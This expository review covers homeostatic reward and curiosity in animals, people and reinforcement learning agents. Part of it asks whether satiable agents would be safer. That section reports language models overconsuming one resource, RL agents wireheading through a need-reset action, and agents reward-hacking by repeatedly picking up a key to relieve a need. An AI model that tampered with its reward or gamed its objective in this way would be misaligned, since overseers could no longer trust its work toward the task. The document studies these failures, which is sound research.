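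The trade-off between needs is just as hard to specify. The drive formula adds deviations in water, temperature and blood sugar as if they were in the same units. If a modeller switches from litres to millilitres, the same water deficit becomes a thousand times larger before the exponent applies. The modeller has to decide how many degrees of cold are as bad as a missing litre of water, and the theory has no rule for this beyond an appeal to evolution. Learning is also harder. An agent that has found water must stay near it to control its thirst but leave to look for food, and Yoshida and colleagues note that this complicates the usual balance between exploring and using what it already knows.

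Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. They call extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge, and add that animals sometimes give up their own stability for their offspring.

### Linking one agent's needs to another's

A designer can add a social motive by making another agent's deficit part of an agent's own drive. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using simulations inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, could either eat the food or pass it to a Partner that had no other source. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10% chance of falling to low at each step, and the run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

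Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also observe the Partner's energy. The third could not observe it, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The fourth version had both the observation and the coupling. Only the two coupled versions learned to keep the Partner fed. The version with coupling alone passed food often and indiscriminately, while the version with both passed it more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low. Observation alone produced no helping. The pattern was the same when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and in a two-dimensional field where either agent could become immobile and need feeding.

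Coupling leads to helping, as expected, because the agent's coupled reward increases when it helps. Yoshida and Man's analysis shows that eating is always the best choice for an uncoupled Possessor, even though the Partner's starvation ends the run for both. This is because a homeostatic agent with high energy has almost no further reward to gain by continuing, so it loses almost nothing when the run stops.

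Yoshida and Man also removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", five numbers computed from its energy by a rule both agents shared. The Possessor learned to decode its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's. The method depends on both agents expressing need in the same way. In the corridor task, pairs with a coupled Possessor survived for roughly 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, against about 350 when the Possessor had the information but no coupling. Coupled Possessors with an untrained decoder still lasted 1,100 to 1,600 steps, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and have not fully explained.

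### Would satiable agents be safer?

Some AI safety researchers worry about an agent that always gains by getting more of something. The standard example is a machine that keeps converting resources into paperclips without limit. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, summarises Pihlakas's case for homeostatic goals as an alternative. Such goals have an optimal range, and going beyond it is bad for the goal itself as well as for everything else. An agent with several needs of this kind also can't make up for neglecting one by oversupplying another.

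The derivation above strengthens the argument. Since drive is never negative, the discounted sum of homeostatic rewards can't exceed $D_0$. An agent that starts with a drive of 9 can receive a total of at most 9, whether it takes three drinks or seizes a reservoir. Once its needs are met, it gains nothing from extra resources, and any plan that risks a large deviation risks negative reward.

An agent that has drunk enough still has a small incentive to guard a reservoir, because doing so makes it slightly less likely to be thirsty tomorrow. If guarding has no drawbacks for the agent, its best policy includes guarding. The bound limits how much the agent would sacrifice to get the reservoir, so the safety of the design depends on other drawbacks being large enough to outweigh the gain. The argument also assumes that the agent's behaviour follows from its reward, and two recent sets of experiments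 give some reason to doubt that.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple balancing tasks. The tasks were purely textual. At each step the model saw the current levels and its latest rewards as numbers, then replied with the amounts it wanted to consume. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps on every task. (Pihlakas has also worked on a separate set of eight gridworld environments, in which agents move around a simple map, with similar themes.)

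Both models could usually hold one variable near its target despite random disturbances. With two independent variables, both models often began well and then consumed far too much of one resource. In one trial, GPT-4o mini's requests for the second resource rose from 15 units at step 31 to 20, then 25, and, with a few interruptions, reached 325 at step 99. By then the second variable was 10,984 units above its target, while the first was 6 units from its target.

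In another task, the model divided ten units between two resources at each step. More of each resource was always better, but with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with splits such as 3 and 7, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the first resource, and it was still doing so at step 100. An explicit hint to balance the two improved performance considerably, though some trials still ended the same way.

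Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that language models may fall back on unbounded maximization. They also suggest that the models may increasingly imitate their own recent outputs. A system trained to predict text might continue the sequence 15, 20, 25 without any tendency to maximize anything. The published examples can't distinguish between these explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose them to illustrate failures, give no total scores, and note that some trials went well to the end. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

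More importantly, nobody had trained these models on homeostatic reward. The rewards were numbers in the prompt and did not change the models' parameters. The study is evidence that a model can understand a bounded goal and still fail to pursue it over many steps. It doesn't test whether training on bounded rewards produces a safer agent.

### An agent that could reset its own needs

Metoyer trained agents on a bounded homeostatic reward and gave them a chance to wirehead, meaning to tamper with the reward signal or the sensor that feeds it. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions. The agent also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. Drive was the sum of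 the squared needs, so it started at 0.75, and no agent could earn more than that from relieving its needs.

In half of the runs, an action that normally does nothing reset all three needs to zero. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in 20 runs for each of four settings, both with and without the reset. Agents learned to solve the task reliably in 71 of 80 runs without the reset, compared with 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, they did so in all 20 runs without the reset and none of the 20 with it.

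An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated that on every one of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and solving the task. The best policy therefore includes some wireheading but also solves the task. The cap met the requirement of the safety argument, since abandoning the task earned less than solving it, but PPO still failed to learn the task and the trained agents earned only about 0.7.

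The agents' behaviour also stayed close to random, and they did not choose the reset action obsessively. A random agent would choose it on 14% of steps, and the trained agents chose it on between 6% and 27%, depending on the setting. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. Metoyer's cautious summary is that PPO failed to learn the task and its behaviour stayed diffuse. The term "wireheading" describes what the reset action makes possible better than what the agents learned.

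Metoyer's proposed explanation is that a nearly random agent already keeps its needs low by using the reset now and then. It collects almost the whole 0.75 this way, and the frequent small rewards from resetting may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. This would fit the split between the two parts of homeostatic reward, since frequent changes in drive make up most of the signal. Metoyer did not test the explanation.

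In one DoorKey setting, the needs helped agents unless a reset was added. Agents with only the task reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs without a reset raised this to 20, and adding the reset lowered it to 1. The improvement came mainly from rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which Metoyer had built into the needs by hand. The need for new views alone helped less than a standard novelty bonus.

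Fast-growing needs caused a different failure, even without the reset. In DoorKey, 18 of 20 runs at one high growth rate ended with agents that repeatedly picked up the key, apparently dropping it each time so they could relieve the same need again. This is a form of reward hacking, but it earned low reward because the other two needs stayed high. At a still higher rate, such agents averaged −0.94 in total discounted reward. In KeyCorridor, the behaviour appeared early in training and then faded.

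These results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with largely the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which matters because the failed agents behaved almost randomly. The calculation that solving yields more reward came after the experiments and assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the real agents saw only part of it. Because of a software flaw, agents got no reward for opening doors at the very start of training. Metoyer recorded predictions in advance, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed.

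One of the failed predictions concerned a penalty for tampering, a small amount that Metoyer subtracted from the agent's reward each time it used the reset. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, though Metoyer had predicted 3. Penalties between the two remain untested. The reset was easy to penalize because Metoyer had built it and knew which action it was. A designer who doesn't know how an agent might tamper with its needs can't set such a penalty.

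## People and monkeys who pay for information they cannot use

Homeostatic reward explains why a hungry student goes to lunch, but not why she finishes a chapter about a shipwreck first, unless we count information as a bodily need. She might be reading because she expects to use the information one day, so her behavior doesn't prove that information is rewarding in itself. A better test is to offer people information they can't use and measure how much other reward they will give up to get it.

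### The price of early news

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues ran such a test with 565 people and four rhesus monkeys (*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, 2024). The people made 150 choices between pairs of offers on a screen. Each offer showed four stacks of one-cent coins, and if a participant chose it, the computer picked one stack at random as the payment. The stacks averaged five, six or seven coins. In a safe offer, all four were the same height, while in a risky offer, some were four coins above or below the average.

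An offer's colour showed whether the computer would reveal which stack it had picked. After an informative offer, the screen showed the number of coins won, and after an uninformative one, it showed a question mark. The coins went into the participant's total either way, and the instructions stated that the information did not affect payment.

People chose the informative offer 69% of the time. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues used choices between offers that paid different amounts to estimate that people would give up an average of 1 cent, or 17% of an offer's average worth, to learn the outcome. The monkeys chose between similar offers of juice. They always saw the amount shortly before the juice arrived, so an informative offer only let them see it earlier, by 3.5 seconds in the basic version. One monkey gave up 16% of its expected juice for this.

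People paid 1.06 cents for news of an uncertain outcome, but they also paid 0.72 cents when all four stacks were the same height and there was nothing to find out. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some participants wanted confirmation that the money was on its way. Only the difference, about a third of a cent, clearly depends on resolving uncertainty, so the full 1.06 cents probably overstates the information reward. The effect of uncertainty was also hard to detect in individuals. The price rose significantly with it in 12% of people and fell significantly in 2%. It rose in all four monkeys, which had much more practice.

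The experiment also tested which kind of uncertainty matters. The table shows three offers that each average six coins. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the amounts, not on the amounts themselves.

| Offer | Stacks | Standard deviation | Range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Moderate risk | 2, 6, 6, 10 | 2.8 | 8 | 1.5 bits |
| High risk | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 bit |

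Both people and monkeys valued news about the high-risk offer most, as the standard deviation predicts. If people valued information by its entropy, they would pay most for news about the moderate-risk offer. They cared about how far the payment might be from its average, so their curiosity in this task depended on the size of the reward at stake. It is less clear how this measure would apply to a shipwreck, where no payment is at stake.

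The people mostly avoided risky offers and the monkeys mostly preferred them, yet both gave up more reward for information when uncertainty was higher, so a taste for gambling doesn't explain the results. The three monkeys tested on timing also valued information more when it came longer before the final reveal. A separate group of 210 people preferred, on average, to learn the outcome immediately rather than about 12 seconds later.

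*Diverse motives for human curiosity* (Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues, 2019) used a related design in which each participant held two lotteries, whose prizes would be added together, and could find out the prize from one of them. Chance alone determined the payment. This design measures which information people prefer, while the coin task also measures how much they will pay for it.

### Do food and information feed one common value?

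If the brain adds information reward to bodily reward, some of its signals should follow the total. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues looked for such a signal in the lateral habenula, a small, deep brain structure that influences dopamine neurons. Habenula neurons mostly fire less for better offers, while dopamine neurons fire more. The researchers recorded 375 habenula neurons in two of the monkeys, along with 294 neurons in the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula.

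Many pallidum neurons responded to only part of an offer. One responded to information, especially when uncertainty was high, but not to juice, and another responded to juice but not to information. In the habenula, most strongly responding neurons tracked the offer's total worth. A single estimate of that worth, based on the monkey's choices, explained much of the activity that separate terms for juice, information and timing could explain. When a neuron responded as if an offer were worth less than usual, the monkey was less likely to choose it.

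The researchers then passed a weak electric current through the habenula for half a second while the monkey viewed an offer. Stimulation during the second offer made both monkeys less likely to choose it, as if it contained 0.164 ml less juice for one monkey and 0.036 ml less for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no clear effect, perhaps because the monkey had more time to reconsider.

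This is the most direct evidence that separate motives contribute to a common value, but it comes from two monkeys. The current may also have activated nerve fibres passing through the habenula. Because the current lowered the value of the whole offer, the experiment doesn't show that the information part of the signal affects choice on its own.

*Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) compared curiosity with hunger in people. Participants arrived hungry. On each trial they watched a magic trick or saw a picture of food. A wheel then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from about 17% to 83%. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret of the trick or receive the food after the session. If they lost, they expected an electric shock, and the researchers had already shown them how strong it would be.

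In the first experiment, 32 people took more gambles when they were more curious about a trick or wanted a food more, even after accounting for the risk. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two effects. In a second experiment, with 29 people, they found no sign that curious people underestimate the danger, which could have explained why they gambled more.

Lau and colleagues then scanned 61 people with fMRI, using magic tricks for half and trivia questions for the rest. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was higher when participants saw an item they would later gamble for than when they saw one they would turn down. When they made the decision, the difference also appeared in the dorsal striatum and the midbrain. The pattern was nearly the same for food and curiosity, although a tiny part of the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to food.

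These results are consistent with a common value but don't establish one. Accepting a gamble involves the same decision and the same possible shock whether the prize is a snack or a secret, so some of the shared activity may reflect the gamble rather than the prize. Each point in an fMRI image also covers many neurons, so the scanner would not distinguish separate neurons for food and information if they lay side by side, as they do in the monkey pallidum.

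In *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information*, Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and colleagues (2022) argue that the reward and information signals are partly independent. They analyzed data from 20 people who chose among three decks of cards to earn points. The computer dictated the first six draws of each game, which let the researchers control how much participants knew about each deck. Participants then chose freely.

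In such a game, reward and information are easily confused because the most rewarding deck may also be one the player knows well. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues simulated a brain with separate systems for reward and information, and found that a standard analysis would wrongly detect both signals in both systems. When they removed the overlap from real brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed only reward, and activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, followed only information. Both signals appeared in the striatum.

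Information was useful in this game because finding a better deck earned more points. The researchers therefore estimated its usefulness with a model of an ideal player and removed that too. Activity in the cingulate still tracked the remainder. But the remainder is useless information only if the model estimates usefulness correctly, which is difficult here because participants didn't know how many free choices they had left.

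The two human studies are compatible if the brain first evaluates food and information separately and combines them later. The monkey recordings show something like this along one pathway. The human studies involve different regions and tasks, so they are better evidence for this general arrangement than for any particular circuit.

Activity in the striatum is also weak evidence that something is rewarding. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* reports this activity when people chose to see images of death, violence or harm, but cautions against concluding that the choice was rewarding.

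### Following one's own progress

A magician can reveal a secret in a minute, but learning a language takes years, and a curious person has to decide what is worth continued effort. Always choosing the activity with the most errors is a poor rule, because some activities are impossible to learn. An alternative is to follow learning progress, the recent fall in prediction error. The error here is the gap between a guess and what actually happened, rather than the reward prediction error. If $e_t$ is the size of that gap on attempt $t$, the simplest measure is

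$$LP_t = e_{t-1} - e_t$$

Someone whose guesses are off by 10 cm and then by 6 cm has made 4 cm of progress. Progress is zero once she has mastered the activity, and averages zero if the activity is random.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people follow learning progress. Their 382 participants guessed which of two foods each member of four families of cartoon monsters would eat. Three families chose by rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose at random. After practicing with each family, participants freely chose which one to play with next, 250 times. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could do as they liked. Every participant received $1.

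Participants expecting a test spent 37% of their time on the random family. The others spent 33% on the easiest, but 52 of them mastered all three learnable families without being asked to learn anything. To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of family $i$ at time $t$ as

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\,PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\,LP_{i,t}$$

$PC$ is the number of correct guesses over the last 15 attempts, and $LP$ is the change between the earlier and later parts of those attempts. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ can vary between people. For more than 70% of participants, this model fitted better than one with only $PC$ or only $LP$.

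However, the weight on progress averaged close to zero and varied widely between people, so some people must have avoided families in which their performance was improving. The model shows that progress influenced people's choices, but not that most people sought it.

Of the participants whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families with a low success rate. The first group also spent less of its time on the random family. Following progress may have helped them learn, but learning could also have led them to follow progress. Someone who is beginning to work out a difficult rule will show progress on it and has good reason to continue.

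Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that learning progress influenced exploration in a different game. Their 55 participants guessed where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge, with no reward for good guesses. One character reappeared over a wide area around a fairly stable centre. Another stayed close to its centre, but the centre often moved. The third was intermediate on both counts. Participants could switch characters whenever they liked.

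People were more likely to stay with a character while their predictions about it were improving. A one-standard-deviation increase in learning progress lowered the odds of switching by about 12%. When people switched, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.27, while the same increase in novelty multiplied them by about 2.4. Novelty therefore had more influence on which character people chose next, though its influence weakened during the game. People did not get better at predicting the widely scattered character, and they liked it least.

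Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, however, reported in 2014 that people's own ratings of their progress did not predict which of 64 games they chose next. Poli and colleagues argue that such ratings are imprecise and that their own measure, which they calculated from each guess, doesn't depend on people noticing their progress. Both results could be right if people respond to progress that they can't report accurately.

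### When people would rather not know

People sometimes avoid information, even when it is free. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a task in which 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours, to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. On each turn, they chose between two tables and turned over one card. They earned nothing while exploring, but received $0.25 for each correct answer in a later test.

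Participants usually chose the table they were less certain about, but when they knew very little about either table, they preferred the one they knew better. This happened on about a fifth of turns. They gained information more slowly as a result, but they decided faster and their learning didn't suffer. The researchers suggest that people sometimes avoid uncertainty to save mental effort, which would mean that participants wanted to know the answer but postponed the hardest part of finding it.

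People may also avoid information because they expect bad news. Someone who wants to be free of doubt about their medical results may still leave the letter unopened because they fear what it says. But people can also feel a strong urge to learn what would have happened after a different choice, even though the answer can bring regret (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026, *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*).

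A few people in the coin task generally disliked early news, though they still tended to value it more, or dislike it less, when it resolved more uncertainty. A single positive weight on information can't describe all these cases. A more realistic model would also include the effort of learning and the pleasure or pain of what a person expects to learn.

### Is curiosity an end or a means?

The main objection to information reward is that curiosity may be a shortcut to other rewards. Knowledge that seems useless today often helps later, and people can rarely calculate how much. A learner that simply sought information would often do better than one that tried to work out its future use each time. It would also sometimes give up other rewards for useless news, just as an animal with a taste for sweetness sometimes drinks sucralose.

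In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths develop the idea that curiosity serves future reward. They imagine an agent surrounded by things it may meet again, each of which will bring a reward if the agent responds correctly. It doesn't have time to learn about all of them, so it should explore whatever will most increase the usefulness of its knowledge. They propose that people approximate this strategy through curiosity.

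One aim can produce different kinds of curiosity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the benefit of studying something is the chance of meeting it again multiplied by the chance of currently getting it wrong. The agent always gets a new thing wrong, gets a half-known thing wrong half the time, and never gets a familiar thing wrong. If it has a 0.3 chance of meeting each again, the benefits are 0.3, 0.15 and 0, so it should study the new thing. If things it has met often tend to return, the chances might instead be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The benefits are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so it should study the half-known thing. Dubey and Griffiths reach the same general conclusion, that the environment determines whether curiosity should favour the new or the partly known.

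Their analysis concerns what curiosity is for and leaves open whether an intrinsic or an extrinsic drive produces it. People may have learned the shortcut, in which case information is valuable because it has led to other rewards in the past, but it isn't itself a reward. Or the shortcut may have evolved, in which case information can be a reward in itself for the learner, even though natural selection favoured that reward for its usefulness. An agent trained only on other rewards could develop a learned taste for information, but engineers would have to build the evolved kind into the reward function.

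The best evidence against a learned shortcut is how long the monkeys kept choosing early news. Under the standard update with a learning rate of 0.1, fifty experiences without reward would reduce a learned value to about 0.5% of its original size. In the timing version of the task, the three monkeys made between about 10,000 and 87,000 choices each and still preferred early news, although it never earned them extra juice. A simple learned value should have disappeared by then. The human results are weaker evidence on this point, because 150 choices in one session are unlikely to undo what people have learned over a lifetime in which information was often useful.

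A third possibility is that people and monkeys value early news because they enjoy anticipating a reward. A monkey that learns of a large reward sooner can look forward to it for longer. This would explain why it gives up more for earlier news, but so would a simple dislike of uncertainty. People and monkeys with opposite attitudes to risk both value information, which counts against theories that explain risk attitudes and the desire for information by one mechanism, but doesn't rule out every role for anticipation.

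Most of the other findings don't show whether people value information for its own sake or for its use. Shared brain activity can't show this, because money also activates the striatum, even though people have to learn what money is worth. Following learning progress would make sense both for someone who enjoys learning and for someone who expects to use the results. Avoiding uncertainty when it is highest also fits both accounts, since either person would want to limit mental effort.

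*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008) provides some support for a shortcut. In the study, people were more likely to choose novel options even when an option's familiarity had nothing to do with the outcome. The researchers suggest that the brain uses novelty to estimate uncertainty, because an uncertain option may turn out to be valuable. That could explain the preference, but it doesn't show whether people learned it or inherited it. To find out, researchers could raise animals in surroundings where early news had never been useful and see whether they would still give up some reward for it.

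## Attraction to randomness in people and in curious machines

A learner that seeks novelty or uncertainty does well when unfamiliar things can teach it something, but it does badly near a source of randomness, because random events stay unexpected however long it watches them. How badly it does depends on which property of an event it finds rewarding.

### Three measures of information reward

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, compare three such properties. Let $s_t$ be the situation that a learner meets at time $t$, and $a_{t-1}$ the action it took just before. Novelty measures how rarely the learner has met a situation. If $f_{t-1}(s)$ is the share of its past experience that situation $s$ makes up, then

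$$r^{\text{novelty}}_t = -\log_2 f_{t-1}(s_t)$$

Surprise measures how improbable an event was, given what came before it. If $p_{t-1}$ stands for the learner's predictions, then

$$r^{\text{surprise}}_t = -\log_2 p_{t-1}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Information gain measures how much the event changes those predictions. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the event, for the action that the learner has just tried:

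$$r^{\text{gain}}_t = \sum_s p_{t-1}(s)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{t-1}(s)}{p_t(s)}$$

Logarithms to base 2 give results in bits, and a fair coin toss carries one bit of surprise. Novelty and surprise can differ. An old friend's face has little novelty, but seeing it in a railway station abroad is very surprising.

Suppose a screen shows one of eight equally likely images each time a learner presses a button. The learner starts as if it had already seen each image once, and then counts what appears. Before the first press, every image has a predicted probability of 1/8, so whichever one appears carries $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits of surprise. That image's count then rises from 1 to 2 and the total from 8 to 9, so its predicted probability becomes 2/9 and each other image's becomes 1/9. This change gives an information gain of 0.045 bits. The table continues the calculation for a learner that has seen all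 eight images equally often.

| Presses so far | Surprise at the next image | Information gain from the next image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 80 | 3 bits | 0.0006 bits |
| 800 | 3 bits | 0.000008 bits |

Surprise stays at three bits, because knowing the odds perfectly does not help anyone predict the next image. But each new image changes the estimated odds less than the last, so information gain shrinks towards zero.

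Novelty depends on what else there is to see. Suppose the learner can look either at the screen, with its eight images, or at a blank wall, and always picks whichever offers more novelty. It will end up seeing all nine sights equally often, so it will spend eight ninths of its time looking at the screen. Each sight then has a novelty of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits, and stays there. With fifty images, the learner would spend 98% of its time looking at the screen.

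This persistence comes partly from defining novelty as a share of experience. Some engineers instead give a bonus that shrinks with the absolute number of times something has been seen, such as one divided by the square root of that number. After a hundred views of each image the bonus is 0.1, and after ten thousand it is 0.01, so other rewards eventually outweigh it. But if the screen shows a different image every time, no count rises above one, so the bonus never shrinks.

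Rewarding information gain can also attract a learner to randomness. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a fair die. If the learner's beliefs are about the current state of the world, including which face is up, it gains about 2.6 bits each time it looks at a new throw, because it resolves the full uncertainty among six equally likely faces. The gain fades only if the beliefs are about the odds. A designer who chooses information gain therefore still has to decide what the information should be about.

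### Curious agents and the noisy television

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 formulation of artificial curiosity used prediction errors directly as rewards, and that its weakness in random environments quickly became apparent. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching television static because it can never predict the next frame. Schmidhuber's first remedy was to reward the agent when its errors shrank over time, an early version of learning progress.

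In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried a different remedy. They considered learning progress too difficult to compute for agents that see images, so they kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict. Their example is an agent watching leaves in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, but it doesn't need to, because the leaves neither affect it nor respond to it.

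To filter out such details, Pathak and colleagues trained one network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. This network has to register whatever the agent's actions change, and can ignore the rest. A second network then predicted the next image in terms of the first network's features. If $\phi(s_{t+1})$ stands for the actual features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ for the predicted ones and $\eta$ for a scaling factor, the curiosity reward is

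$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Pathak and colleagues tested their curious agent in a maze of nine rooms built from the video game Doom, where the only task reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, an ordinary reinforcement learner never found it, whereas the curious agent learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, which probably means two out of three, since each method was run only three times. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with static, it still solved the 270-step task, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

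Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it earned nothing for doing so. The researchers suggest that dying sent the agent back to scenes it could already predict, so it had to stay alive to see something new. Its curiosity could also run out. When they continued training the agent on the third level, it met an obstacle it could not pass and soon had almost nothing left to learn from the part it could reach. The average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98.

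*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents were trained without points or any signal that a game had ended. Curious agents using features like those of Pathak and colleagues still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each brick removed earns points and also makes the pattern more complicated and so harder to predict. A curious agent trained on many more copies of Mario in parallel discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies became so long that the game software broke down.

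These results probably overstate how useful curiosity is elsewhere. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers place new things along the path to success, so an agent that looks for new things tends to score points. In a few games where new things did not lie along that path, the curious agent did worse than random play.

The games also contained little randomness of the harmful kind, so Burda and colleagues tested its effect in a nine-room maze. They put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Without the television, agents with both curiosity and a reward for reaching the goal usually learned to reach it every time, while agents with the goal reward alone never found it. With the television, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

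The filter that had worked against static did not protect these agents. An agent's actions don't affect static, but they do change the picture when it has a remote control. A network trained to recognise those actions is therefore likely to register the change on the screen, and the randomness gets through the filter. Burda and colleagues note that a regular process can attract an agent in the same way if the agent's model is too simple to learn it, because the model's errors stay high.

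According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, rewards based on counting visits reliably avoided the trap in small grid worlds. This fits the calculation above, because these worlds have so few distinct sights that every count rises. The method doesn't work for an agent with a camera, which almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

### People searching for money among random images

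Many researchers believed that people are not drawn to noisy televisions, and few of us would watch static for long. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested people in a setting closer to the television with a remote control. Participants saw an image with three discs below it, and clicking a disc took them to another image. They had to find one of three banknote images five times, and knew the three images were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Nobody told them how the 61 images were connected.

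Six of the images formed a path to the money. On each, one disc led a step closer and another led to one of two trap images, from which the participant had to start again. On the fourth image, one disc led instead to a region of 50 other images, which contained no money. There, two discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.

The researchers also arranged for each participant to find the same banknote every time, worth 2 francs for some and 3 or 4 for others. The chance of reaching the other two banknotes was about one in a hundred million. After the first success, a participant who had found 2 francs had good reason to look for something better, while one who had found 4 francs had none. Whichever disc a participant first clicked at the fourth image led to the random region, so everyone visited it at least once.

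Modirshanechi and colleagues recruited 63 people through a university website and analysed data from 57, whose average age was 24. Of the six they excluded, two did not finish and four took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. The researchers treated such long searches as a sign of inattention, but strong attraction to the random region could also explain them. If it does, excluding those four people made the attraction look weaker than it was.

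During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but not the random images. Between the first and second halves of the search, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about the same amount. In the four later searches, people who had found a less valuable banknote searched longer and spent more of their time among the random images.

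The 21 people who had found 2 francs kept returning throughout the experiment. Their searches were about as long in the fifth round as in the second, though the evidence for a flat trend is moderate (a Bayes factor of 3.7). Some of the 17 who had found 4 francs also kept exploring the region, although no better prize existed. The experiment ended after the fifth success, so it is unknown when either group would have lost interest.

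Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a sheet with some of the images and asked them to draw the connections. Thirty of the 57 reconstructed the whole path from the traps to the last image before the money, and at least three quarters drew each individual link correctly, so participants had not simply forgotten the way. Those in the 2-franc group who knew how to reach their reward still didn't know where 4 francs might be, so some further searching was reasonable. It remains unclear why so much of it took place among random images.

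Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four computer models to participants' choices. Three learned two sets of values, one for money and one for an information reward, and combined them to choose a disc. The information reward was novelty in one model, surprise in another and information gain in the third. The fourth model had no information reward and explored only because its initial estimates of the money were high. The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the choices of the rest.

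The novelty model fit most participants best in all three prize groups, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to the human data on 43 summary statistics, such as the share of time spent in the random region. When the researchers simulated participants with a known model, their method always identified that model, so it could distinguish the four models.

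The comparison was reasonably fair to information gain. All the models included forgetting, and a learner that forgets the odds can gain some information by returning to learn them again. Even so, the information-gain model predicted people's behavior less well.

The result is weaker as a claim about what goes on in people's heads. The models with an information reward had 27 adjustable parameters each, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as tools for summarising data rather than theories of thought. Novelty did better than three alternatives, but there may be a better explanation that wasn't tested. The flat trend in the 2-franc group doesn't settle the question either, because it matches none of their simulations of agents with no interest in money. In those simulations, agents seeking novelty or surprise spent more time in the random region from round to round, and agents seeking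 information gain spent less.

Other experiments fit the idea that new sights attracted people more than unpredictability did. In Poli and colleagues' game, participants liked the most widely scattered character least, but that character only reappeared in new places, whereas each click in Modirshanechi and colleagues' random region could bring up a new picture. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to switching channels and to endless scrolling on social media, though they did not study social media users. Extra clicks also took only time, and a charge for each click might have sent participants back to the path sooner.

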